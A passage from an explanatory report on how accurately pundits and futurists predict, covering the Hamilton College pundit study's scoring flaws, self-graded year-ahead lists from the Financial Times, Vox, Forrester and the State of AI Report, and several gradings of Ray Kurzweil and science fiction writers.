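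According to the executive summary from Hamilton College, the students drew 25 of these people at random and later added the columnist George Will because of his enormous media presence. The sample includes politicians, such as Nancy Pelosi and Lindsey Graham, as well as journalists. If an analyst could not find five testable predictions by someone, another person from the list took their place. This practical rule excluded the vaguest commentators from the results.

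For most columnists, the students read 20 randomly chosen columns. For television guests, they read every appearance, up to 20. They compiled a dictionary of predictive phrases and rated each from 1 (cannot happen) to 5 (will happen), with 3 for a hedge. Two analysts read each person's material separately and then agreed on a final list of predictions. They threw out untestable statements and conditional predictions whose condition was never met, such as one by Kathleen Parker that depended on Sarah Palin becoming president.

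The pundits made few testable predictions. Thirty columns by Maureen Dowd of the New York Times contained 11 clear, testable ones. One rejected statement was "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary", which no grader could judge true or false. Twenty articles by Parker contained six predictions. Mike Huckabee, a candidate in the Republican primaries, "talked prolifically" but made only ten.

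Each person received a score from −10 to 10:

score = 10 × (right − wrong) ÷ all testable predictions

A prediction counted as right if it leaned the right way, so "probably" and "definitely" earned the same credit. The score was 10 times a fraction whose numerator was right predictions minus wrong ones and whose denominator was all predictions, including hedged ones. The economist Paul Krugman had 15 right, one wrong and one hedged, for a score of 10 × (15 − 1) ÷ 17 = 8.2, the highest in the study. The conservative columnist Cal Thomas had one right and 14 wrong, for −8.7, the lowest.

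| | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Score | Students' verdict against a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 | Better |
| Kathleen Parker | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6.7 | Undecided |
| Nancy Pelosi | 20 | 3 | 4 | 6.3 | Better |
| David Brooks | 13 | 2 | 4 | 5.8 | Undecided |
| George Will | 18 | 14 | 16 | 0.8 | Worse |
| Sam Donaldson (ABC) | 7 | 9 | 9 | −0.8 | Worse |
| Lindsey Graham | 13 | 27 | 1 | −3.4 | Worse |
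| Cal Thomas | 1 | 14 | 0 | −8.7 | Worse |

The score does not account for sample size. Wheaton (2011), in *How Accurate Is Your Pundit?*, points out that Parker ranks above Pelosi with four correct predictions to Pelosi's 20.

### Does the coin-flip verdict hold up?

Of the 26 people, the students found that six did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 did not differ significantly from one. They concluded that pundits as a group were no better than a coin. Two features of their significance test make those counts unreliable.

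One problem is that the test counts hedges as failures, because it divides correct predictions by all predictions. This makes the comparison with a coin unfair, since a coin can't hedge. George Will hedged 16 of 48 predictions and got 18 of the other 32 right. A coin would have got about 16 of those 32 right, yet the students classed Will as significantly worse than a coin. David Brooks got 13 right and only two wrong, but came out undecided because of four hedges. Any penalty for hedging belongs in a separate measure from accuracy. There is a case for a penalty, since hedges tell the audience nothing and a pundit who hedges every hard question will look accurate on the rest.

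The other problem is how the students calculated the p-value, the probability of getting such a result by luck. For someone with k correct predictions out of n, they used the chance that coin flips would get exactly k right. The usual test adds the chances of all results at least as extreme. This barely changes the p-value for Krugman's 15 out of 17, which rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. But the p-value for Will's 18 out of 48 rises from 2.6% to 5.6%, above the usual 5% threshold.

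The students called their method "more conservative" than the usual one, but it is more lenient. They knew that the usual method gives higher p-values and would count fewer people's results as significant. The flaw is clearest with large numbers. The chance of guessing exactly 500 out of 1,000 coin flips correctly is only about 2.5%, so their method would count a perfectly average result as significant.

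Recalculating from the students' own tables gives these counts:

| Method | Better than a coin | Worse | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published: exactly k, hedges as failures | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Usual test, hedges as failures | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| Usual test, hedges left out | 7 | 2 | 17 |

The recalculated rows use a two-sided test, which doubles the one-sided probability, because the students were looking for both good and bad performers. Only six people have significant results under all three methods. Krugman, Pelosi, Ed Rendell and Chuck Schumer did better than chance, and Graham and Thomas did worse. Even these results slightly overstate the evidence, because 26 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average if everyone were guessing at random.

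The college's press release, *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study*, gives another set of counts, with nine better, two worse and 14 undecided, for a total of 25 people. A one-sided test gives the same counts when one leaves out both the hedges and Will, though that may be a coincidence. The total number of predictions also differs, with 472 in the press release and executive summary but 436 in the full paper's tables.

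Those tables contain 229 correct predictions, 130 wrong ones and 77 hedges. The correct predictions make up 53% of the total but 64% of those in which the speaker took a side, so "no better than a coin" is too harsh a summary of this sample. The students also argued that scores drift towards zero as people make more predictions, because a line fitted through the 26 scores sloped slightly downward. The slope was about −0.028 per prediction, so the line falls only 1.2 points on a 20-point scale between six predictions and 48.

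The Hamilton summary calls the students' work the first test of its kind, but The Monkey Cage's *Dubious prognoses* (2011) points out that Lee Sigelman and colleagues had already scored predictions by panellists on The McLaughlin Group, a television talk show. They found that the panellists were right 50.1% of the time.

A coin flip is also an odd standard for either study, because many of the predicted events were nowhere near 50–50. The students call several of the correct predictions obvious, including Dowd's that large numbers of American troops would stay in Iraq for years and Brooks's that the government would put oversight of the economy in place after the financial crisis. A 64% hit rate could be poor if a well-informed reader would have got 80% of the same predictions right, but nobody has estimated how well such a reader would do.

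### One election, many predictions

The students also found that liberals predicted more accurately than conservatives. The Democrats won the presidency and gained seats in Congress in November 2008, so any Democrat who predicted a win for the party seemed to have foresight. Pelosi and Schumer would have predicted Democratic wins anyway. Graham, a close friend of the Republican candidate John McCain, was still predicting a McCain victory two days before the vote, despite clear polling against it. He worded this prediction in different ways, and each version counted as a separate miss.

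This repetition also makes the p-values too small, especially for the politicians, because the tests treat every prediction as an independent trial. Howard Wolfson, the communications director for Hillary Clinton's campaign, made 18 predictions. Most were that Clinton would win the nomination or the presidency, so a single upset decided many of them at once.

The students tried to remove the effect of the election by leaving out predictions about the November vote, and liberals still did better. This removed only part of the effect, because many of the remaining predictions concerned the primaries or the next president's policies, which also depended on who won. The students were cautious about applying the result to other years. The journalist Megan McArdle, quoted in Reason, compared the pundits to fund managers whose strategy happens to suit one year's market. She proposed having the same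 people predict the same yes-or-no events over several years.

The evidence for the other traits that the students linked to accuracy is even weaker. People with law degrees did worse, for example, but the sample included only eight of them. The analysis also tested about 30 variables at once, so one or two would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

### Predictions on request and predictions in public

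Tetlock's experts answered questions that a researcher had chosen and had to rate every outcome, so they could not skip a hard question or give a vague answer such as "it could happen". Because Tetlock knew each probability and could apply a statistical rule to the same questions, the study measures fairly well what experts can foresee. But readers and viewers never saw those ratings. An expert who rated a coup in Saudi Arabia 2 out of 10 on the form might still have written a column warning that one was coming.

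Pundits in print choose their own subjects and wording, and they may not be trying to forecast at all. The students thought that Rendell, then the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, seemed to be reciting party rhetoric, and it was Wolfson's job to say that Clinton would win. If Tetlock had privately asked Wolfson in the spring of 2008 to rate her chances from 0 to 10, the answer might have been quite low. The Hamilton study scored public statements, whether or not the pundits believed them.

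Only the Hamilton approach tests punditry as published. Its hit rates reflect a mix of skill, choice of easy subjects and party loyalty, but so do the predictions the audience receives. Tetlock's results are much stronger evidence about expert judgment. They can support a guess that columns are overconfident too, especially since the Hamilton students found far more "will" and "won't" than "probably", but they don't give a hit rate for columns. The only evidence on that from these two studies covers 26 people over 16 months.

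## How often do year-ahead lists in the press come true?

A few publishers later grade their own lists. In most of these gradings, between half and four-fifths of the predictions came true. This record is far larger than the Hamilton students' record of 26 people, but the publishers chose the questions, the grading rules, and whether to publish the results.

### What the publishers report

The Financial Times begins each new list by reporting how the last one did. Introducing the list for 2026, Neil Buckley wrote that the newspaper's writers usually get a couple of their 20 predictions wrong, and sometimes four or five. For 2025 they got seven wrong, "our worst tally ever", of which Buckley names six. The writers had expected a peace deal in Ukraine, no fall in US interest rates, no quarrel between Elon Musk and Donald Trump, no big tax-raising budget in Britain and a bitcoin price above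 $200,000. They had also doubted that electric vehicles would reach a quarter of global car sales. They got five wrong for 2024, according to the newspaper's *Forecasting the world in 2025*.

Seven misses in 20 is a hit rate of 65%. If a reader treats each yes or no as 80% confidence, the Brier score is 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% every time. The drop from the usual hit rate may be mostly luck, though. If four misses is typical for a year, seven or more would happen about 9% of the time even if the writers' skill hadn't changed.

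The newspaper also runs a competition for readers, and the winner for 2025 got 18 right. The winner is the best of all the entrants, so this score doesn't show that readers forecast better than journalists. About one in 80 people with the writers' 65% hit rate would get 18 or more by luck, so a few hundred entrants would be enough to produce such a winner.

Forrester, a technology research firm, reviews its predictions every autumn. Future Perfect, a section of Vox, reviews its own on 31 December. The news site Semafor (2025) reviewed its technology predictions at the end of the year. Some individuals also grade their own predictions. The marketing consultant Kevin Indig marks ten in Search Engine Journal's *Scoring My 2025 Predictions*. John Battelle, who has published a list every year since 2003, marks twelve in Battelle Media's *Grading My 2025 Predictions*. The investor Tunguz reports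 a score of 7.85 out of 10 in *Grading 2025 Predictions*. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of AI by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the longest record with a published total.

| Publisher | Year | Graded | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Probabilities given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 2024 | 20 | 15 | – | 5 | No |
| Financial Times | 2025 | 20 | 13 | – | 7 | No |
| Future Perfect (Vox) | 2025 | 25 | 19 | 2 undecided | 4 | Yes |
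| Forrester | 2024 | 6, a selection | 3 | 1 undecided | 2 | No |
| Forrester | 2025 | 6, a selection | 4 | – | 2 | No |
| Semafor | 2025 | No count | "mostly right" | – | – | No |
| Search Engine Journal | 2025 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Battelle Media | 2025 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Tunguz | 2025 | 10 | 7.85 points in all | – | – | No |
| State of AI Report | 2025–26 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | No |
| State of AI Report | All rounds since 2018 | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | No |

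Forrester's rows are the least informative. *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) and *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2024?* (2024) each cover "some" of the hits and misses, and neither gives the total number of predictions. A firm that got only 15 of 50 predictions right would still have plenty of hits to show. Forrester also published its review of 2025 before the end of October, when its verdict on the prediction that TikTok would be neither banned nor sold in the US was "So far, so true".

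The evidence for some of Forrester's hits is indirect. It predicted that three out of four companies building ambitious AI agent systems on their own would fail. It counted this as a hit, citing an MIT report that 95% of organisations investing in generative AI were getting no return and estimating that spending on agents was doing about as badly. Nobody had counted the companies that tried to build agents alone. For 2024, Forrester predicted that 60% of employees would get training in prompt engineering, the skill of writing instructions for AI. Its survey found that 61% had some training in using AI for work, a broader category.

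Partial credit makes a large difference to the scores of individual lists. Battelle's hit rate is 58% if only full hits count and 71% if each of the three "pushes" counts as half. Tunguz gave 0.6 to the prediction that "the IPO market rips". Software companies raised $12.3 billion by going public in 2025, more than three times the 2024 figure but less than a tenth of the 2021 figure for technology companies. A fractional score fits that mixed result reasonably well, but another grader could defend 0.3 or 0.9.

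Battelle acknowledges that some of the marks are loose. Battelle calls one hit, that health care would be the year's most interesting story after tech politics, "entirely subjective". To score another, that streaming services would become a major home for live events, Battelle first asked the AI model Claude for a verdict and then listed examples.

The Financial Times and Vox published the results of their 2025 predictions on the last day of that year, so their 2026 lists are still ungraded in early December 2026. One Financial Times prediction already looks doubtful. Chris Giles expected central banks, led by the US Federal Reserve, to keep cutting interest rates in 2026. At the end of October, Mouynes (2026) wrote in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* that the Fed's expected cuts had not happened.

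### What Vox's win rate hides

Future Perfect is the only publisher in the table that gave a probability with every prediction, so it is the only one whose list has a Brier score. Its *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) counts a prediction as a "correct call" if it had more than 50% and the event happened, or less than 50% and the event did not happen. By this rule, 19 calls were correct, four were incorrect and two were undecided. Counting each undecided one as half a win gives a "winning percentage" of .800. Leaving them out gives 19 out of 23, or 83%.

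These are the 23 decided forecasts:

| Stated probability | Happened | Did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5–20% | – | Congress abolishes the Department of Education (5%); Jerome Powell leaves as Fed chair (10%); Congress passes a major tariff bill (20%); new application for a psychedelic therapy (20%) |
| 25–30% | Gambling scandal suspends an All-Star (30%) | Trump has a positive favorability rating (25%); bird flu pandemic (25%); Affordable Care Act repealed (30%); Iran gets nuclear weapons (30%); major lab claims AGI (30%) |
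| 40% | – | Musk and Trump still friends |
| 55–65% | Musk still the richest person (55%); farm antibiotic sales rise (55%); bird flu kills 30 million farmed birds (60%); electric cars pass 10% of US sales (65%); California's animal welfare law survives in Congress (65%) | Max Verstappen wins the Formula 1 title (60%) |
| 70–75% | US road deaths below 40,000 (70%); Benjamin Netanyahu still prime minister (75%) | Bitcoin passes $200,000 (70%); ceasefire in Ukraine (75%) |
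| 80–90% | Another state bans lab-grown meat (80%); Charli XCX wins a Grammy (90%) | – |

The squared errors add up to 3.56, so the Brier score is 3.56 ÷ 23 = 0.155, clearly better than 0.25. The two undecided forecasts, on Argentina's inflation and US dietary guidelines, could have moved the score to between 0.148 and 0.188.

The win rate counts all correct calls equally. A 5% forecast that the Department of Education would be abolished and a 40% forecast that Musk and Trump would remain friends each counted as one win, but their Brier penalties were 0.0025 and 0.16. The four incorrect calls account for more than half of the total penalty, and the Ukraine ceasefire forecast alone added 0.56.

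The win rate is also misleading about the gambling forecast. Dylan Scott gave it a 30% chance, and it counted as a mistake because the event happened. But Vox made four decided forecasts at 30%, and one came true, which is about what good calibration would produce. The forecast about Charli XCX's Grammy counted as a full win, though the verdict on it begins "And…water is wet," which suggests the outcome was easy to predict.

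If the stated probabilities had been exactly right, Vox's writers would have averaged about 16.5 correct predictions out of 23. They got 19. Perfectly calibrated forecasters would do at least that well about one year in six, so this is only slight evidence that the writers were too cautious.

It is harder to tell whether the exact percentages added anything. The writers' average confidence was 72%, and someone who made the same 23 calls and said 72% every time would also have scored 0.155. All six calls with at least 80% confidence were right, which suggests some ability to tell safe calls from doubtful ones. But four of the five least confident calls were also right, and most of the errors were in the middle of the range. With so few forecasts, either pattern could be luck.

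### Eight rounds of the State of AI Report

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is part of an annual survey of AI research, industry and politics. Each October's edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them as hits, partials or misses, with a one-line reason for each. A separate audit, State of AI Report (2026), counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 predictions over eight rounds. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

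The latest round had only two full hits. Before it, the strict hit rate was 31 out of 59, or 53%. Most of the drop comes from five partials, the most in any round. Four of those were predictions that joined an event to a consequence: opposition to data centers would spread across the US and sway elections in 2026; Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and the Supreme Court would strike it down; a film made with AI would win major praise and cause a backlash; and a cyberattack would happen and lead to an emergency debate at NATO or the UN. Such predictions are much harder to satisfy. If each half has an independent 50% chance, both come true only 25% of the time, but partial credit rewards the author for one half.

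The team graded the data center prediction in October, before the November elections that it partly concerned. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) still lists it among the report's strongest predictions, while noting that its official grade is "partial".

The audit's breakdown by topic stops at the 2024 predictions. Adding the ten latest verdicts from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) brings it up to date:

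| Topic | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
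| Talent and tools | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Benaich's team concludes that it is better at predicting what researchers and companies will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. This is plausible, since a takeover can collapse for reasons that nobody outside the negotiations knows, but the sample is small. Industry and research predictions together had 17 full hits out of 29, against 6 out of 19 for hardware, geopolitics and investment. A gap that large would appear by luck about one time in twelve, and more often once we account for the team picking out its strong and weak topics after seeing the results.

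Some of the scoring looks generous. In 2021 the team predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy on a standard test, then 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. This was scored as a hit because of a Google model that reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, which meets neither condition. In 2023 the team predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top 10 of the main US chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. This was scored as a hit on the grounds that an earlier song had "already" done so and another had reached number 27 in Germany.

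A third questionable hit is about a large AI company and a maker of chips for running AI models. The team says it never edits a prediction after publication, but according to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 slides "broadened" the wording of this one to "acquires or builds". Counting all three hits as misses would lower the strict hit rate only from 48% to 43%.

The team argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as a specific benchmark being beaten within a year. Many of them are, but at least five are predictions that something will not happen or that things will go on as before, for example that rivals would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's market position, or that global AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments. Four of these five were hits and the other was a partial. Without them, the strict hit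 rate is 29 out of 64, or 45%.

The biggest gap in the record is that the predictions came without probabilities, so a reader can't tell how well calibrated the team was. If the team thought each prediction had an even chance, 33 hits out of 69 is almost perfect calibration, but if it was 80% sure each time, it was badly overconfident.

### Were the misses only early?

According to the audit, the misses were errors of timing more than direction. The team cites its 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. That didn't happen, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. It also cites its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which happened later than expected. The scorecard also includes a 2021 prediction that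 Anthropic would establish itself as a "third pole" of AGI research. The team marked it as a miss in 2022, but Anthropic is now one of the leading AI companies.

Other misses had nothing to do with timing. The team expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off in 2025, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. It also expected Apple's research to speed up the move towards AI that runs on personal devices. Apple did ship such features, but its research did not drive the trend. The audit attributes the first miss to underestimating investors' enthusiasm and the second to picking "the right trend and the wrong protagonist". It doesn't sort all 23 misses by cause, so the claim that timing is the main problem rests on a few cases.

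A year-ahead prediction that comes true after the year ends should still count as a miss. A reader who acted on the 2018 chip prediction, for example, would have been about three years too soon. Benaich's team accepts this and writes that one-year scoring should penalize early predictions.

The nine predictions for 2027 are mostly specific. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. The team says it writes every prediction to be checkable, with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but the last one is only "AGI 2027", with no definition.

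### Why these hit rates can't be ranked

The table may not be a fair ranking, because the difference between Vox's 83% and the State of AI Report's 48% could come entirely from the questions. Vox's list includes several events that its writers considered very unlikely, and those forecasts counted as correct when the events didn't happen. The State of AI Report mostly predicts that unusual things will happen, so its list has no equivalent of the 10% forecast on Powell. Without a base rate for each question, a grader can't adjust for this.

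Even predictions about the same event can differ in difficulty. The Financial Times predicted that Musk and Trump would not fall out, and counted it as a miss. Vox gave them a 40% chance of staying friends, defined the end of the friendship as three public and unambiguous insults in the year, and counted it as a win. Battelle predicted that the two would tire of each other but avoid an all-out fight in the press, and gave the prediction half a point.

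Lists for the same year also tend to fail together. The Financial Times and Vox both expected bitcoin to pass $200,000 in 2025 and the fighting in Ukraine to end or pause. Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, also expected an end or a pause to the fighting, as its president, Ian Bremmer, acknowledges in a review in GZERO (2025). A publisher may do badly simply because the year was surprising, so comparing a 2024 list with a 2025 list partly measures the difference between the years.

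A hit rate also doesn't count events the list left out. Semafor's review is unusual because it has a section on these. Its writers count only one clear mistake, but they say they missed three of the biggest technology stories of 2025: cheap Chinese AI models, AI coding tools, and the circular deals in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. The launch of the Chinese model DeepSeek in January took nearly $600 billion off Nvidia's market value.

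### Who agrees to be graded

The publishers in the table all chose to publish their results. Most publishers of year-ahead lists don't, and those with poor records have the most reason not to. Grading may also change the lists, because writers who expect it have a reason to pick checkable events, and perhaps safer ones. The published success rates are therefore probably higher than those of ungraded lists, though nobody knows by how much.

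Some forecasters review their predictions without making a score public. In *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*, the media company GZERO gives a prose verdict on each of the ten top risks that its parent, Eurasia Group, listed for 2025. It calls the first, a worsening lack of global leadership, "an easy call". Stratfor's *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026) says that a transparent record of accuracy is essential, but only subscribers can read the results.

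Two outside projects scored forecasters who had not volunteered to be scored. In one, Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama, examined 135 year-ahead outlooks that 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and the IMF, published over a decade. Mouynes used a public set of scoring rules, and a second researcher scored every outlook independently. About 22 outlooks (16%) named the event that went on to move markets, and only three explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio.

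The 16% is not a hit rate, because an outlook could make ten correct predictions and still fail Mouynes's test by omitting the year's main shock, as Semafor did with DeepSeek. The test is demanding, since some shocks may be unforeseeable a year ahead, but it is closer than a hit rate to what readers of these outlooks want to know. Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm that competes for clients with some of the firms in the sample.

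HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) is a better comparison for the hit rates in the table. It takes 14,035 measurable forecasts from 670 prediction threads posted since 2008 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and grades the 5,807 that had come due by late November 2026. Of these, 41% came true "cleanly", with partly true ones counted separately. That is lower than any full-year record in the table except the State of AI Report's latest round.

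Hacker News commenters weren't trying to build a good record for publication, so the gap is what one would expect if people who volunteer their records look better than average. But the forum's forecasts differ in other ways too, including their time spans, which ranged from days to years. One that the site lists as successful, that Anthropic would probably go public in November 2026, was made on 12 November, a week before the company did so.

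## How far does the result depend on who does the grading?

Most of the publishers with a record of year-ahead predictions graded themselves. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did too, but outsiders have also graded his predictions. Kurzweil puts his accuracy at 86%, while one outside grader put it at 7% and two groups of volunteers put it at 42% and 30%.

### Four grades for Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the thing to arrive within a year or two after the deadline. By his grading, 86% of the predictions were correct if those 12 are included and 78% if they are not.

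Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. In 2022 Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded the list as it stood when Diamandis cited it. Of the 59 predictions Luu found clear enough to rate, 4 (7%) had come true. Counting every arguable case as correct would give 7 out of 62, or 11%.

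The 86% and the 7% are scores for different sets of predictions. Kurzweil graded only his predictions for 2009, while more than half of those on the Wikipedia list are for 2019, and other graders have also found his 2019 predictions much less accurate. So part of the gap comes from the difference in predictions, not the grader.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". According to *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers from two online forums judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The second group had nearly the same instructions and marked all but one of the statements,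 so the 12-point difference probably comes mostly from who did the marking.

Armstrong's instructions, in a companion post also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, were lenient in some ways. Volunteers could count anything that had happened by the end of 2011 and were not to mark a prediction down for being obvious. But Armstrong also told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording. His example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which looks like a forecast of the September 11 attacks only to someone who already knows about them.

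One of the two forums was Reddit's futurology section, whose members are unlikely to be hostile graders. If volunteers from there found fewer than half of the statements true even with a two-year grace period, 86% is much too high.

### Cables, glasses and dictation

Armstrong had first graded ten of the predictions alone, as a trial. Comparing his marks with Kurzweil's and Luu's shows where the graders disagree.

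| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Armstrong | Luu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct | Weakly true | No |
| People use eyeglasses with built-in displays | Correct | – | No |
| Most text comes from dictation software | Partially correct | False | – |
| Computers range from the size of a ring to that of a thin book | Essentially correct | – | No |

The graders hardly disagree about the facts behind Kurzweil's prediction that cables "are disappearing", but the verdict depends on whether the phrase means that cables are becoming less common or that they are mostly gone. Kurzweil points to the spread of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and notes that he never claimed the cables had already gone. Armstrong saw an office full of cables but also a rise in wireless parts. Luu replies that even in 2022 cables had not come close to disappearing.

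Kurzweil counts his eyeglasses prediction as correct because companies such as NEC and Brother had made wearable displays and some American soldiers used them. He had not predicted that they would be common. Luu objects that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so limited uses like these can't make the prediction a success. Luu has the better argument, because if a few specialist users are enough, the prediction was already close to true when Kurzweil made it.

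Kurzweil's most clearly generous mark was for dictation. He had predicted that dictation software would produce the majority of text, and he admits that it did not. He still marked the prediction "partially correct" because dictation apps for phones had become popular in December 2009. This helps explain why he found only three wrong predictions in 147, though it doesn't inflate the 86%, which leaves out partial hits.

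A grade can depend on which wording of a prediction the grader uses. Luu graded Wikipedia's paraphrase of a Kurzweil prediction, "People use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books." He rejected it because the sentence joined the sizes with "and", and people used only the book-sized computers. Kurzweil's own sentence was about the range of computers with high-resolution displays, and fewer examples could satisfy it.

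Splitting sentences into separate predictions also changes the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, but only trivially true. The passage scores 50% if it is graded as two predictions and zero if it is graded as one.

### Luu's review of futurists

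Luu reviewed predictions by Kurzweil and several others to find out which ways of predicting had worked in the past. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by reputation for accuracy. Luu graded predictions as written and left out any that used the word "may".

| Futurist | What Luu graded | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
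| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia list | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | First part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| John Naisbitt | *Megatrends* | Too vague to score |
| Alvin Toffler | *Future Shock* (1970) | Mostly too vague |
| Jacque Fresco | *Looking Forward* (1969) | Mostly too far ahead |
| Gerard O'Neill | *2081* and *The Technology Edge* | Mostly too far ahead |
| Buckminster Fuller | One interview | Too few predictions |

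Luu blames shallow knowledge and a habit of extending trends without asking what drives them. Dixon, for example, saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. The 10% is fairly generous to Dixon, because Luu gave credit for correct predictions even when the stated reason was wrong.

Luu also looked at people who had done better. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu scored them at 4.5 out of 9. Giving credit for the right direction would raise that to 7 or 8. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme views. Luu also praises 1990s memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders for their "uncanny accuracy", although the memos had no timelines and Luu could not score them.

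This comparison is weaker evidence than the futurists' scores. Luu picked the successful people from memory and acknowledges that this could introduce biases. The praise for Microsoft also rests on a general impression of the memos, and Luu refuses to turn that kind of credit into a percentage for futurists. The low scores are fairly good evidence that these futurists' specific predictions were poor. To support the claim that deep knowledge makes people accurate, someone would need to choose a sample before knowing who had been right.

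### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

A few months earlier, another review was much more favorable. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Critics often reply that people are bad at predicting such things. To test this, Karnofsky paid the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions that three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, made in their nonfiction.

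Karnofsky chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Its graders marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in a third category for ambiguous cases and near misses. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky then used the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

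Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky left the ambiguous group out of the hit rates in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The last two columns below treat that group differently.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | With half credit | Counting them all as misses |
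|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 45% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 34% | 28% |

Luu argues that a near miss is still a miss, so only the truly ambiguous cases should be excluded. Each writer's score would then fall between the two extremes in the table. The way partial hits are counted changes a score by at most nine or ten points, so it can't explain why Asimov and Clarke score several times as high as Luu's futurists.

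Different rules about what counts as a prediction explain some of the rest. Arb gave full marks to a passage in which Asimov wrote that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the fullest. Luu would not have graded that passage, or any prediction that an existing trend would grow somewhat. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, and Arb usually gave those the author's average time horizon.

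Vagueness doesn't fully explain the gap between Karnofsky's results and Luu's. Karnofsky also reports results for difficult predictions about technology that had a definite date. Across the three writers, 11 of these were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous. That is 61% right if the ambiguous predictions are excluded and 44% if they count as misses. The sample is tiny, and the people who rated the difficulty knew the outcomes, but even the lower figure is far above Luu's 10% for Dixon.

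The choice of people probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on telephone screens. These predictions are specific but fairly restrained, whereas Luu's futurists tended to predict that many parts of life would be transformed at once. Heinlein also wrote a lot of what Karnofsky calls "outlandish stuff about space travel", and he got only one of 17 difficult predictions right, excluding one ambiguous prediction.

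### Counting votes on the same futurist

Kurzweil is the only futurist both Luu and Karnofsky assess. Karnofsky calls his record between "mediocre" and "fine", based on grades from Armstrong's volunteers, who found about as many true as false predictions for 2009. In a later grading of 105 predictions for 2019, false and weakly false marks outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

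Luu objects that this counts "weakly true" as true, and disputes how Armstrong added up the marks. About 12% of all the marks for 2019 were "true". But if one averages the marks for each prediction, with 1 for "true" and 5 for "false", only 3 of the 105 averages round to "true". Luu therefore thinks 3% is closer to the real figure.

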